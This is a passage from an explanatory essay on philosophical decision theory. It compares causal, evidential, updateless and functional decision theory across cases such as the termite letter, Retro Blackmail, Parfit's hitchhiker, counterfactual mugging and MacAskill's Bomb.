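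Ellery Eells answered such examples in the early 1980s with what philosophers call the *tickle defence*. The lesion presumably makes people smoke by giving them a craving, and they can notice this craving (the "tickle") before they decide whether to smoke. Suppose that 80 per cent of people with the craving have the lesion, whether or not they smoke. Someone who feels the craving should already be 80 per cent confident that she has the lesion. Smoking gives her no further evidence that she has it, so EDT permits her to smoke.

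Eells applied the same argument to Newcomb's problem. If the prediction and the choice both depend on the agent's beliefs and desires, and she can inspect these, then her choice gives her no further evidence about the prediction, so she takes both boxes under EDT. Later writers used mathematical models of deliberation to argue that this defence of EDT fails. Huttegger replies in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that it succeeds on a better understanding of rational deliberation, though he calls his proposal modest.

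Soares and Levinstein use the termite letter partly because they think this defence fails against it. The smoking lesion requires people to be unsure of their own desires, whereas the homeowner can know that she wants to keep her house and her money and still not know whether she will pay. The predictor has forecast the outcome of her deliberation, and she is still deliberating, so her choice is still evidence about the termites.

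Whether the tickle defence works here depends on how the letter's sender made his forecast. If he went by something the homeowner can check for herself, such as how she answered earlier letters, she can work out what he predicted. If he predicted that she would pay, the letter means that she has no termites, and refusing saves her $1,000. If he predicted that she would refuse, she has termites, and paying would add to her losses. In both cases EDT agrees with CDT that she should refuse. The tickle defence fails only if he can predict her choice better than she can from everything she knows about herself.

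One-boxing depends on the same condition, as in Neal's example of the philosophy student who could infer that her opaque box was empty. If the chance of termites is 50 per cent, EDT recommends paying on receipt of the letter whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time, which is also the threshold for taking one box. An evidential theorist who uses the tickle defence to justify not paying will therefore have trouble explaining why she should still take one box.

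### The prisoner and the red light

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with Lewis that EDT mismanages the news, but they don't think Newcomb's problem proves it. The right answer to that problem is still controversial, and other theories also recommend taking one box, for reasons other than getting good news. Functional decision theory recommends it because the agent's decision procedure influences the prediction, and Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory because the agent would have wanted to bind herself to taking one box at the start of her life, before anyone made a prediction. A convincing argument against EDT needs a case where EDT recommends something plainly foolish and its rivals don't.

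In one example, kidnappers toss a fair coin in private. They will release John unharmed if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. First they put him through two rounds in a cell. In each round a light flashes, green 90 per cent of the time if the coin landed heads and red 90 per cent of the time if it landed tails. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that any later flash is certain to be red. After each round, the kidnappers erase his memory of it. He is sure that he always makes the same choice when he sees red. He now sees a red light and doesn't know which round it is.

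If John doesn't pay, he should be 90 per cent confident that he faces torture. If he does pay, he knows that he is someone who rigs the device whenever he can. The light in front of him might then be a second flash that he rigged, in which case it gives him no new evidence about the coin. He should therefore be less confident that he faces torture, so according to EDT he should pay.

How much lower the probability of torture is if John pays depends on how evidence works for someone who doesn't know what time it is, which philosophers dispute. On a minority view, it is no lower. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid the dispute by making one of the two flashes bright and the other dim, with a second coin deciding the order, so that John never has the same experience twice. Given that he sees a dim red light, for example, the probability of torture is 90 per cent if he doesn't pay and about 86.7 per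 cent if he does. He spends at most $2 for this difference of 3.3 percentage points, so EDT recommends paying if he would give more than about $60 to avoid torture.

Their figures imply the following averages for 1,000 people with each policy:

| | Never pay | Always pay |
|---|---|---|
| People who suffer torture | 500 | 500 |
| Red flashes they see beforehand | 900 | 945 |
| Red flashes the other 500 people see | 100 | 145 |
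| Share of red flashes that precede torture | 90% | 86.7% |
| Dollars spent | 0 | 1,090 |

Paying protects nobody from torture, but it adds 90 uninformative red flashes, which make each red flash a slightly weaker sign of torture. Isaacs and Levinstein therefore use the evidential theorist's favourite question, "Why ain'cha rich?", against EDT. One-boxers can point to their money, but the people who pay here are poorer and just as likely to be tortured as everyone else.

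EDT can also recommend paying to avoid information. In a variant of Newcomb's problem, experimenters will reveal what is in the opaque box before you choose unless you pay them $1. If you saw the contents, EDT would tell you to take both boxes, and the predictor would probably have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty, so you pay not to see them. Isaacs and Levinstein consider this less damaging, since the dollar keeps you from making a later choice that you now expect to regret. John's case is different because he has no later choice that his dollar could improve.

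They also think their case has advantages over the termite letter, which they accept supports the same charge. Their case needs no exotic predictor, only John's ordinary knowledge that he would act the same way in the same situation. They add that he can't use the tickle defence, because his actual choice matters, not what he feels beforehand. This seems less certain, because if John notices that he is about to pay, he already has good evidence that he would have paid in the other round, and his final choice may add very little. He is in much the same position as someone playing against a copy, except that his copy is himself in the other round.

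### How evidential theorists reply

Ahmed denies that EDT is like an ostrich in any objectionable sense. His *Evidential Decision Theory* (2021) defends thinking about what your decisions reveal rather than what they cause. According to Isaacs and Levinstein, he reserves the comparison for theories that recommend manipulating your beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that convinces you everything is fantastic. EDT doesn't recommend the pill, because taking it is no evidence that things are fantastic. Isaacs and Levinstein accept this but think John still wastes his dollar.

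A comment on *anthropic uncertainty in the evidential blackmail problem* argues that an attacker could target the followers of any theory, so the researcher's success doesn't count against EDT in particular. But the researcher, like Newcomb's predictor, responds only to what the agent would do, and an agent that would refuse to pay loses nothing to her.

An evidential reasoner might also refuse if it could be a simulation. Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, argues that an agent who may be inside the predictor's simulation reasons more impartially, because it doesn't yet know its position in the problem. Suppose the researcher predicts the agent by running one simulation, in which the agent always receives the message. Suppose also that the agent cares about the real agent's money and thinks it is equally likely to be any of the agents that see the message.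 Given that it receives the message and refuses, the probability of a scandal is then only 0.8 per cent, because the simulated agent sees the message whether or not there is a scandal. The expected loss is about $1.2 million from refusing and about $100.1 million from paying, so EDT recommends refusing. Like Neal's argument about Newcomb's problem, this one doesn't apply if the researcher can predict the agent by studying its code without running it.

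The most direct reply is that the agent should pay. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) defends EDT in a related case, where someone who may wake up more than once, without remembering earlier awakenings, accepts a pair of bets that loses her about $5 however a coin lands. If she could commit beforehand, EDT would recommend against taking both bets. If she couldn't, the essay argues, the foreseeable loss doesn't make the second bet a mistake, because she should act on what she believes now rather than what she believed earlier.

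By the same reasoning, the comparison between $100.2 million and $0.6 million includes situations that the agent can rule out once it has the message. Among agents that receive the message, those that pay lose $100 million and those that refuse lose $150 million. Schwarz preferred this comparison for blackmail, where it favoured the causal reasoner's decision to pay. Here it favours EDT, so a causal theorist must also hold fixed whether the scandal is real when comparing agents. The reply is less convincing in John's case, because an evidential theorist can say that payers do better there only by counting red flashes instead of people.

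## Can an agent fix itself by committing in advance?

The causal reasoner who pays the researcher $100 million and the evidential reasoner who pays in response to the termite letter would both have committed to refusing if they could have done so in time. This suggests a simple fix, in which agents keep following CDT or EDT but make their commitments early.

### What a causal reasoner would pay

Suppose you follow CDT and learn that Newcomb's predictor, who is right 99 per cent of the time, will examine you tomorrow. Today you can sign a contract that forces you to take one box. Signing raises your expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000, so you should be willing to pay up to $979,000 to sign.

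The philosopher Simon Burgess explained in 2004 why causal reasoners would pay for such commitments. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Burgess and James Joyce accept that CDT's advice changes once the prediction has been made, and think a rational person's choices may be inconsistent over time in this way.

A causal reasoner wouldn't want every such commitment. She would turn down a free contract that stopped her from smoking in the smoking lesion problem, because signing wouldn't remove the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the two problems must therefore differ in a way that matters to the choice itself, although CDT treats them alike once the time for commitments has passed. A causal theorist can reply that the problems differ only in timing, since an early commitment causes the prediction and nothing the agent does causes the lesion.

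### Theories that don't recommend themselves

In 1982, Brian Skyrms asked when a decision theory would recommend its own adoption. Meacham makes the question precise in *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010). Suppose we list what a follower of the theory would do in every decision an agent might face. The theory is *self-recommending* for that agent if no other list scores better by the theory's own way of calculating.

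Meacham allows that a decision theory can fail to recommend itself without being at fault. Someone who knows that a coin landed heads, but expects to forget it before she can bet, would do better with a rule that always bets on heads, but only because her memory is unreliable. He therefore considers only agents who expect to keep their values, learn from evidence in the normal way and follow the theory without lapses. Even for these agents, CDT and EDT fail to recommend themselves in some cases.

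CDT can fail even when nobody makes a prediction. In a puzzle by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers Eve every piece within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, but if she accepts infinitely many pieces, she will lose her place in Eden, which is worth 10. Accepting one more piece never turns a finite number into an infinite one, so if Eve thinks each choice has no bearing on the others, CDT recommends accepting every piece, and she ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. CDT itself would give a higher score to a rule of taking the first hundred pieces and stopping.

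Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne blame Eve's inability to bind herself, and don't think it makes her irrational. Meacham replies that an Eve who could bind herself would face a different problem, with more acts to choose from. Omniscience would help her too, but nobody would excuse a theory's bad advice on the grounds that omniscient agents don't need it. Binding also doesn't always rescue a causal reasoner. If Newcomb's predictor made her prediction before you were born, no commitment of yours could affect it, so CDT would never recommend making one.

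### Before and after the copying

Soares and Fallenstein show how much the timing matters, using the example of an agent that can rewrite its own code. The agent is about to play the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself. As before, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect.

| Time | Event | CDT's advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent may rewrite itself | Rewrite yourself to cooperate |
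| 2 | Someone copies the agent | – |
| 3 | Each of the two agents may rewrite itself | Don't |
| 4 | The two agents play | Defect, unless you rewrote yourself |

At time 1 there is only one agent, and any change it makes to its code will be copied. Rewriting itself to cooperate therefore causes both players to cooperate, which gives it a payoff of 2 instead of 1. If it hasn't done this by time 3, rewriting itself would change only its own move. CDT favours defecting whatever the other agent does, so the agent leaves its code unchanged. The other agent reasons identically, and they get 1 each.

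The agent wants the same thing at both times, but it holds different facts fixed when it works out what would happen if it acted differently. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that giving an agent the right goals isn't enough to determine what it will try to achieve.

They also ask what a causal reasoner would turn itself into if it could adopt any decision theory. It would become an agent that always judges an act by what committing to it at the moment of rewriting would have caused. Such an agent takes one box if the predictor examines it after the rewriting, but both if she examined it before. This matters because anyone with an old copy of its code can present it with a problem that began before the rewriting.

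### Retro Blackmail

*Retro Blackmail* exploits this weakness. It has the same researcher, virus and sums as Counterfactual Blackmail, but the researcher already has the agent's original code. Before she decides whether to release the virus, the agent has a chance to install a patch that would make it refuse to pay. She knows this, so she has to predict whether an agent with the original code would install the patch.

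If the agent installs the patch, she will have foreseen this and will leave it alone. But a causal reasoner doesn't see the decision this way. It regards the agent in her prediction as a separate individual whose choice it can't affect, and compares its own losses, in millions of dollars, in two cases:

| | She predicts that it installs the patch | She predicts that it declines |
|---|---|---|
| It installs the patch | 0 | 150 |
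| It declines | 0 | 100 |

If she predicts that the agent will install the patch, there is no virus and the patch makes no difference. If she predicts that it will decline, she releases the virus, and an agent that can still pay loses $50 million less than one that can't. Declining is never worse and sometimes better, so the agent declines. She has foreseen this, so she releases the virus and the agent loses $100 million.

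The agent would even pay to stop the patch from being installed. If *π* is the probability it assigns to her predicting that it will decline the patch, then declining saves it $50*π* million on average. Soares and Fallenstein note that *π* can consistently be 1, depending on how one draws the causal graph. Suppose *π* is 1 and someone is about to install the patch but will stop for $49 million. The agent expects to lose $149 million if it pays him ($49 million to him and $100 million to the blackmailer) and $150 million if it doesn't, so it pays.

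Offering the patch earlier, even before the researcher obtains the code, doesn't help. She will still base her prediction on the original version, and nothing the agent does after it starts running can change what that version would do. A causal reasoner *writing* the original code would make the agent refuse, because the code causes the prediction. So Soares and Fallenstein don't think programmers can build a CDT agent and leave it to correct how it makes decisions.

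Neal's argument about simulations can give the agent a reason to install the patch. Suppose the researcher predicts the agent's choice by running a simulation, and the agent cares about the real agent's money but can't tell whether it is the real agent or the simulation. Installing the patch might then cause the researcher to hold back. With *π* at 1, installing it saves the real agent $100 million if the agent choosing is the simulation, and costs $50 million if it is real. The agent should install the patch if its probability of being the simulation is above a third. As in Newcomb's problem, this argument doesn't apply if the researcher can predict the agent without simulating it.

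### Choosing a policy before looking

An agent could get the benefit of an early commitment without having made one. When it has to act, it can ask which policy would have been best to adopt before it observed anything, and then follow that policy. Soares and Fallenstein call this *policy selection* and credit the philosopher David Gauthier with advocating it in 1994. A decision theory that works this way is *updateless*, because the agent chooses its policy without first updating its beliefs on what it has seen.

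The computer engineer Wei Dai built the idea into what became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm knows its own source code, receives a string of data that contains all its memories and perceptions, and must choose an output. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes out a version that first gives every possible policy *f* a score:

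EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *E*) × U(*E*)

The sum runs over the possible courses of events *E*. M(*f*, *E*) is the probability of *E* if the algorithm implements *f*, and U(*E*) is the utility of *E*. The algorithm first finds the highest-scoring policy without using its data, then looks up what that policy prescribes for the data it has received.

In Counterfactual Blackmail, a policy of refusing scores higher than one of paying, so the agent refuses even if it faces the virus.

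This works even if the agent scores policies by what adopting them would *cause*, as long as it scores them from a time before the researcher got its code. At that point, adopting a policy of refusing would cause her to find an agent that refuses. In Retro Blackmail, the researcher works from the agent's original code, so no moment in the agent's life is early enough. A causal version of policy selection has to use the same probability of a virus, *v*, for both policies. Paying then costs 100*v* and refusing costs 150*v*, so the agent pays. An evidential version would refuse, because the agent's policy is evidence of what the original code would do. UDT also refuses, because it treats the agent's choice as fixing the output of its algorithm everywhere, including in the researcher's prediction.

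### Paying for a benefit you already have

In blackmail cases, a policy of refusing keeps the blackmailer from making the threat. Sometimes a good policy brings a benefit first and requires a payment later. In a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, you are dying in the desert when a driver offers to take you to the city if you will pay her $1,000 from a cash machine there. She can't make you pay once you arrive, but she can tell with 99 per cent accuracy whether you are lying when you say you will. You value your life at $1,000,000.

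Once you reach the city, you gain nothing by paying. CDT tells you to keep your money, and so does EDT, because you already know that you are safe. If you know yourself well enough to foresee this, you can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave you behind. If she is equally accurate about people who would pay and people who wouldn't, the two policies have these average costs:

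Pay: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,990

Don't pay: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

Paying is the better policy whenever she is right more than about 50.03 per cent of the time.

Newcomb's problem has the same structure if both boxes are transparent. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher, the predictor puts in the million only if she expects you to leave the $1,000 behind when you see that both boxes are full. You see two full boxes. Taking both gives you $1,001,000 and taking one gives you $1,000,000, so CDT and EDT agree that you should take both. But their followers rarely face that choice, because the predictor usually foresees what they would do and leaves the large box empty. If everyone takes whatever is there when the large box is empty, the averages at 99 per cent accuracy are:

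Take one box if both are full: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010

Always take both: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

This is the case where EDT fails to recommend itself, because by its own calculation it is better to be someone who leaves the $1,000 behind than someone who follows EDT.

Many people would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect the difference comes from the details of the stories, since cheating the driver means betraying someone who saved your life. They conclude that such intuitions deserve little trust, and that if it is rational to commit to an act, it should also be rational to act as though you had committed to it.

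Schwarz thinks you should take both transparent boxes, even though people who take one nearly always end up richer. His *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* describes an undergraduate class in which few of the one-boxers were reasoning as EDT does. Many of them agreed that their argument, which was about commitment, also supported taking one transparent box. Schwarz has no objection to people binding themselves, but he thinks someone who has really done so no longer decides anything when she reaches the boxes and carries out her plan like an automaton. So a rational agent might end up taking one box, but could never rationally decide to. Policy selection doesn't fit this description, because the agent needs no earlier act of binding and works out what to do when the time comes.

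Schwarz also doubts that it is worth becoming a one-boxer in case you meet Newcomb's predictor. In *Newcomb's Revenge*, a demon fills the opaque box only if you *would* take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone should take both of the demon's boxes, but committed one-boxers get $1,000 while two-boxers get $1,001,000. If neither the predictor nor the demon ever errs, being a one-boxer gains you $999,000 in the original problem and loses you $1,000,000 in this one. Becoming a one-boxer is therefore worthwhile only if you are more likely to meet the predictor than the demon. A reader commented on Schwarz's post that you are, because people constantly judge each other's character to decide whom to trust, and hardly anyone rewards untrustworthiness. That seems right about ordinary life, but it makes the case for becoming a one-boxer depend on which predictors are common.

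### Counterfactual mugging

The hitchhiker who pays has had his life saved, but in *Counterfactual Mugging*, a problem Vladimir Nesov published on the discussion site LessWrong in March 2009, the person who pays gets nothing. An honest and perfect predictor called Omega tells you that it has tossed a fair coin. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay $100 on tails. The coin landed tails, and Omega asks you for the $100. Your answer affects nothing else.

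Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing, so you would have good reason to agree in advance to pay. As LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* explains, followers of CDT and EDT would also agree beforehand, but they refuse once they know the coin has landed tails. Paying would then cost them $100 and bring them nothing. An updateless agent still uses the calculation from before the toss, so it pays.

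Policy selection therefore requires some agents to hand over money after they know they have lost. In a thousand such encounters, about 500 agents with a policy of paying would receive $10,000 each, and the other 500 would lose $100 each.

### Should you use what you have learned?

The natural objection is that a rational agent should use all its information. If you know what each act will get you, you should take the one that gets you most, so nobody should pay Omega. But this principle also rules out paying the driver out of self-interest and leaving the $1,000 in a transparent box. The agent has already benefited in those cases, but she keeps the benefit whatever she does next. Someone who accepts the principle can still pay the driver out of gratitude, but she can't accept the argument from policies in the driver's case and reject it only for Omega.

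Defenders of updateless theories reply that their agents do use what they learn. A policy might be to take an umbrella if you see rain and leave it at home otherwise, and you have to look outside to follow it. In ordinary cases, choosing a policy first and updating first lead to the same act. They can lead to different acts when what happens in one situation depends on what you would do in another, as when Omega's payment on heads depends on what you would do on tails.

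Soares and Fallenstein add that an agent that chooses among all policies can always choose to act as an updating agent would, so by its prior beliefs it can't do worse than an updating agent. This is true, but the critic objects that prior beliefs are the wrong ones to use. Once the coin has landed tails, the $4,950 includes winnings that you know you won't receive.

Meacham has answered a similar complaint about cohesive decision theory, which tells you to do what you would have bound yourself to do at the start. Critics asked why you should do what seems reasonable by your initial beliefs when you now have better ones. He replies that if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by your current beliefs, the question assumes that the standard theory is right. He thinks we should judge the theories by whether they give sensible advice in particular cases. On that view the objection doesn't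 prove cohesive decision theory wrong, but counterfactual mugging is a case in which many people find the updateless advice absurd.

A symmetrical version of the problem makes paying look better. Suppose Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and then pays you $10,000 if you would also have paid had it landed the other way. Someone who always pays makes $9,900 for certain, while someone who always refuses makes nothing. CDT still recommends refusing, because your payment doesn't affect what you would have done if the coin had landed the other way. An evidential reasoner who sees heads can pay without being updateless, because she can treat her payment as good evidence that she would have paid on tails.

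Another approach separates commitment from decision theory. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* suggests that the intuition for paying comes from something like cooperation with your past self. This makes paying easier to understand if you once agreed to the bet, but it helps less if you had never thought about Omega before it asked for your money, because you then have no agreement to honour.

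Updateless theories also need to say which prior beliefs count. Meacham considers using an agent's first beliefs in life, but finds that arbitrary. He prefers the beliefs she ought to have if she had no evidence, and also mentions those of an ideal observer in her situation. If Omega had used a digit of pi instead of a coin, the theory would have to say whether the agent should pretend not to know arithmetic. These choices can change what the agent should do. With Nesov's payoffs, paying is the better policy only if the prior probability of heads is above 1 in 101. If the agent's own past beliefs count, someone who was once 99.5 per cent sure, for bad reasons, that the coin would land tails should refuse. Someone who thought the coin was fair should pay, even though both can now see that it landed tails.

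## Do theories built for predictors do better, and by what standard?

A theory that selects policies must still specify what adopting a policy would change. In Retro Blackmail, an agent that selects policies by their causal effects pays the researcher, because she already has its code and its choice comes too late to affect her prediction. A causal reasoner comparing two acts imagines her body performing each one and holds the prediction fixed. A reasoner using functional decision theory (FDT) instead imagines her decision procedure producing each answer, and the prediction changes with the answer.

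### Setting the output instead of the act

Soares and Levinstein's rule for FDT differs from CDT's only in replacing do(*a*), which sets the act, with a term that sets the output of the agent's algorithm:

FDT: choose the act *a* with the highest Σ P(*s* | do(FDT(*P, G*) = *a*)) × *u(a, s)*

FDT(*P, G*) is the output of the agent's decision algorithm when it runs on her probabilities *P* and her graph *G*. The graph is like a causal graph, except that it also has arrows for logical connections. Their slogan is "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action." For Newcomb's problem, the graph looks like this:

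```
FDT(P, G) ──► Act ──────────────────────► Winnings
    │                                        ▲
    └───────► Prediction ──► Opaque box ─────┘
```

CDT sets the act and leaves the prediction unchanged. FDT sets the node on the left, the agent's algorithm, which changes both the act and the prediction. FDT therefore gives both acts the same values as EDT does, but FDT and EDT differ on the termite letter. No arrow runs from the homeowner's algorithm to the termites, so under FDT she refuses to pay.

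Yudkowsky and Soares call the link between the algorithm and the prediction *subjunctive dependence*. Two systems have it when they compute the same function. Calculators on opposite sides of the world both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. Causal dependence is a special case, as when a scribe copies down a calculator's answers and would write something else if it displayed something else. A coincidental match doesn't count. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the one in Tokyo. According to *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), EDT changes a great deal in the agent's model of the world to evaluate an act, CDT changes as little as possible, and FDT falls somewhere in between.

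FDT also handles observations differently. An agent who sees two full transparent boxes intervenes on the node for her algorithm's response to full boxes, rather than conditioning on what she sees. If that response were to take both, the predictor would probably have left the large box empty, so she takes only the large box. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that she can reason this way without believing that signals travel back in time.

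Yudkowsky's *timeless decision theory*, which he wrote up in 2010, already had the agent choose as if determining the output of an abstract computation, but only after updating on its observations. Wei Dai's UDT dropped the updating. Soares and Levinstein describe FDT as a generalisation of UDT and a successor to the timeless theory. They also cite the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, who used a very unusual version of CDT to argue in 2012 that causal decision theorists should take one box. Schwarz thinks FDT closely resembles Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory and David Gauthier's account in *Morals by Agreement*.

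The table compares the three theories on the earlier cases, assuming that any predictor is highly accurate and that EDT has no tickle defence.

| Case | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes | One box | One box |
| Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Death in Damascus | Unstable | Stay | Stay |
| Random coin | Don't buy | Buy | Buy |
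| Death on Olympus | Go to a city | Climb | Climb |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Abstain | Smoke |
| Termite letter | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |
| Mechanical Blackmail | Pay | Pay | Refuse |
| Hitchhiker, once in the city | Don't pay | Don't pay | Pay |
| Transparent boxes, both full | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
| Johnny's button | Unstable | Don't press | Depends on the graph |

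Soares and Levinstein prefer a graph for Johnny's button in which being a psychopath is a matter of how one would act. Johnny's algorithm then determines whether he is one, and he shouldn't press. But they acknowledge another possible graph, in which psychopathy sometimes takes over a person's choices and FDT decides only the rest of the time. They work through a similar case, *Murder Lesion*, in which 20 per cent of people have a lesion that makes them more willing to shoot a tyrant but also makes them miss. Hitting him is worth 10 and missing is worth −30. Whenever FDT is in control, the chance of a lesion is still 20 per cent, so shooting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−30) = 2, and FDT recommends it. With the same kind of graph, Johnny should press, because whenever FDT is in control, pressing is worth 8.9, as CDT first calculated. FDT has no rule for choosing between the two graphs.

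### Supposing the impossible

Yudkowsky and Soares consider this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Pearl showed how to work out a causal graph from observation and experiment, but nobody has an equivalent method for logical connections. An algorithm's output on a given input is a mathematical fact. If the agent's algorithm in fact outputs "one box", then supposing that it outputs "two boxes" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is 3159. To evaluate any act that it doesn't recommend, FDT needs a *logical counterfactual*, a claim about what would follow if a fixed computation had a different output.

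Schwarz points out that mathematicians reason from impossible suppositions in proofs by contradiction, but that anything follows from such a supposition. By that reasoning, if FDT in fact recommends one box, it is true that the opaque box would be empty if FDT recommended two, but it is also true that the box would contain a million dollars, or a round square. He also asks whether we can hold FDT's answers to other problems fixed when we suppose that it answers one problem differently.

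A third worry is that the agent would have to stay certain of basic arithmetic while accepting something that arithmetic rules out, which ordinary probability theory forbids. Schwarz therefore doubts Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that FDT satisfies James Joyce's theorem deriving expected utility maximisation from simpler conditions on preference and belief.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people manage this kind of reasoning. We can see that elliptic curves would have different properties if Fermat's last theorem were false, and an FDT agent needs only the narrower skill of judging how a prediction would change. They add that a deterministic causal reasoner also imagines doing things she cannot do. Schwarz replies that her case is different, because a world in which you take one box is possible. He asks why FDT doesn't have the agent make another supposition that could be true, that she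 is the kind of agent who takes one box. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar proposal, in which the agent imagines using a different decision function. They think the original difficulty returns, because she would also have to imagine that everyone who had predicted her actual function responded to the new one.

The right counterfactuals usually seem obvious to someone reading about these cases. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests this is because a reader stands outside the problem and can imagine putting a different agent into it, while the agent does not have that outside position. The FDT column in the table relies on graphs that people drew from outside the problem.

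### An opponent that copies you 80 per cent of the time

Exact copies are the easy case. Suppose you play the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, with 2 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, against an opponent that has matched your choice in 80 per cent of past games. You have always cooperated. Here are three invented opponents with that record:

| How the opponent works | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
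|---|---|---|
| Runs your algorithm, then reverses the answer 20% of the time | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Runs your algorithm 40% of the time, and otherwise cooperates two times in three | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Ignores your algorithm and cooperates 80% of the time | 1.6 | 2.6 |

FDT recommends cooperating only with the first. In general, cooperating is better when switching your algorithm's output from defecting to cooperating would raise the opponent's chance of cooperating by more than 50 percentage points. You can't work out the size of that increase from the record alone.

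At least the first two opponents contain an exact copy of your algorithm. Suppose instead that you are a computer program and your opponent is an older version of you. Both programs are deterministic, and they agree on 80 per cent of problems. Each has a single fixed output on the problem in front of you. The 80 per cent is how often they agree across many problems, so it doesn't determine what the older program would do in this one if your output were different. Soares and Levinstein think the outputs of similar algorithms should still vary together, but they acknowledge that there is no full theory of what makes two algorithms similar.

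One of the uses Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind for FDT is voting. In their example, an agent can pay $1,000 to vote and receives $1,000,000 only if she and nine others all vote. Ten CDT agents stay home unless they already expect the others to vote, while ten FDT agents all vote. Real voters reason in only roughly similar ways, so applying FDT to them requires a measure of how similar their reasoning is.

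### Predictors who don't run your algorithm

The philosopher William MacAskill argues that most predictors have nothing like a copy of the agent. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), he imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. On the most natural reading, FDT treats this as a mere correlation and recommends two boxes. The same goes for Neal's predictor with her categories and bowling scores. MacAskill says that without an account of subjunctive dependence, FDT is a "promissory note" rather than a new theory.

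*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* treats subjunctive dependence as one of the assumptions of Newcomb's problem, from which one-boxing follows. Abram Demski, who commented on a draft of MacAskill's critique, suggested that defenders could accept two-boxing against the predictor who knows only nationalities. MacAskill thinks FDT would then lose much of its motivation, because the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor works. That loss seems smaller given Neal's examples, in which one-boxing does become less appealing once we know how the predictor works.

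MacAskill next objects that a tiny change in how money gets into the opaque box could reverse FDT's recommendation. Suppose a physical condition makes people likely to take one box and also, by some blind process, puts money in the opaque box. FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose somebody examines people for the condition and puts the money in if she concludes that they will take one box. She is making a prediction, so FDT presumably recommends taking one box. We can imagine a series of cases between these two, with examiners who understand less and less of what they are doing, or physical processes that gradually become more like a predictor. FDT's recommendation must change somewhere in the series, and MacAskill finds it implausible that such a small difference could matter so much.

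Any theory that maximises expected utility can change its advice when a quantity crosses a threshold. With prizes of a million and a thousand, FDT recommends taking one box when the agent's output would change the chance of a full box by more than 0.1 percentage points. If dependence grew gradually along MacAskill's series, the values of the two acts would change gradually too, and it would be unremarkable for the advice to change where those values are equal. But this reply assumes that dependence comes in degrees, and defining those degrees requires the missing theory of dependence.

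MacAskill also doubts that there is any fact about which algorithm a physical system runs. A foreign calculator might put a minus sign in front of every answer where ours shows none, and omit it where ours shows one. It computes the same thing as ours if people there use the sign to mark positive numbers, but something different if the sign means what it does here. Likewise, whether a predictor's simulation runs your algorithm might depend on how its outputs are interpreted. FDT isn't the only view that needs an answer, since anyone who thinks that minds are computations must also say when a computation is taking place.

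### The bomb

Solving all these technical problems would still leave MacAskill's best-known case, *Bomb*. You must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take that box. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put the bomb in the left box only if she predicted that you would take the right one. Her error rate was one in a trillion trillion, and she left a note saying that she predicted you would take the right box. You are the last person alive, and nobody will ever predict your actions again.

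CDT and EDT recommend paying $100 for the right box, while FDT recommends taking the left box, which contains the bomb. A policy of taking the left box saves you $100 but kills you with a probability of 10⁻²⁴, so it is better unless you value your life at more than $10²⁶. MacAskill thinks any plausible theory must satisfy a principle he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*: if you are certain what each act will bring, choose the one with the highest payoff.

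Demski replied in a comment on the critique that taking the left box is optimal by the same probabilities that define the case. In Demski's view, a decision problem should come with a procedure that reliably puts agents into it, and we should judge agents by how they do under that procedure. Of a trillion trillion people who would take the left box, about one would find a bomb there, and the rest would save $100. MacAskill's point is that you know you are the unlucky one. The two sides disagreed about counterfactual mugging for the same reason, but the updateless answer is much harder to accept in Bomb, because the agent gives up her life so that other possible versions of her can save $100.

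Another commenter noticed that the case doesn't specify what the simulated you saw. If the simulated you saw an empty left box, it would have taken that box, so a bomb there means that the predictor made a mistake, and UDT also recommends taking the right box. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* specifies that the predictor forecasts what you would do on seeing the bomb.

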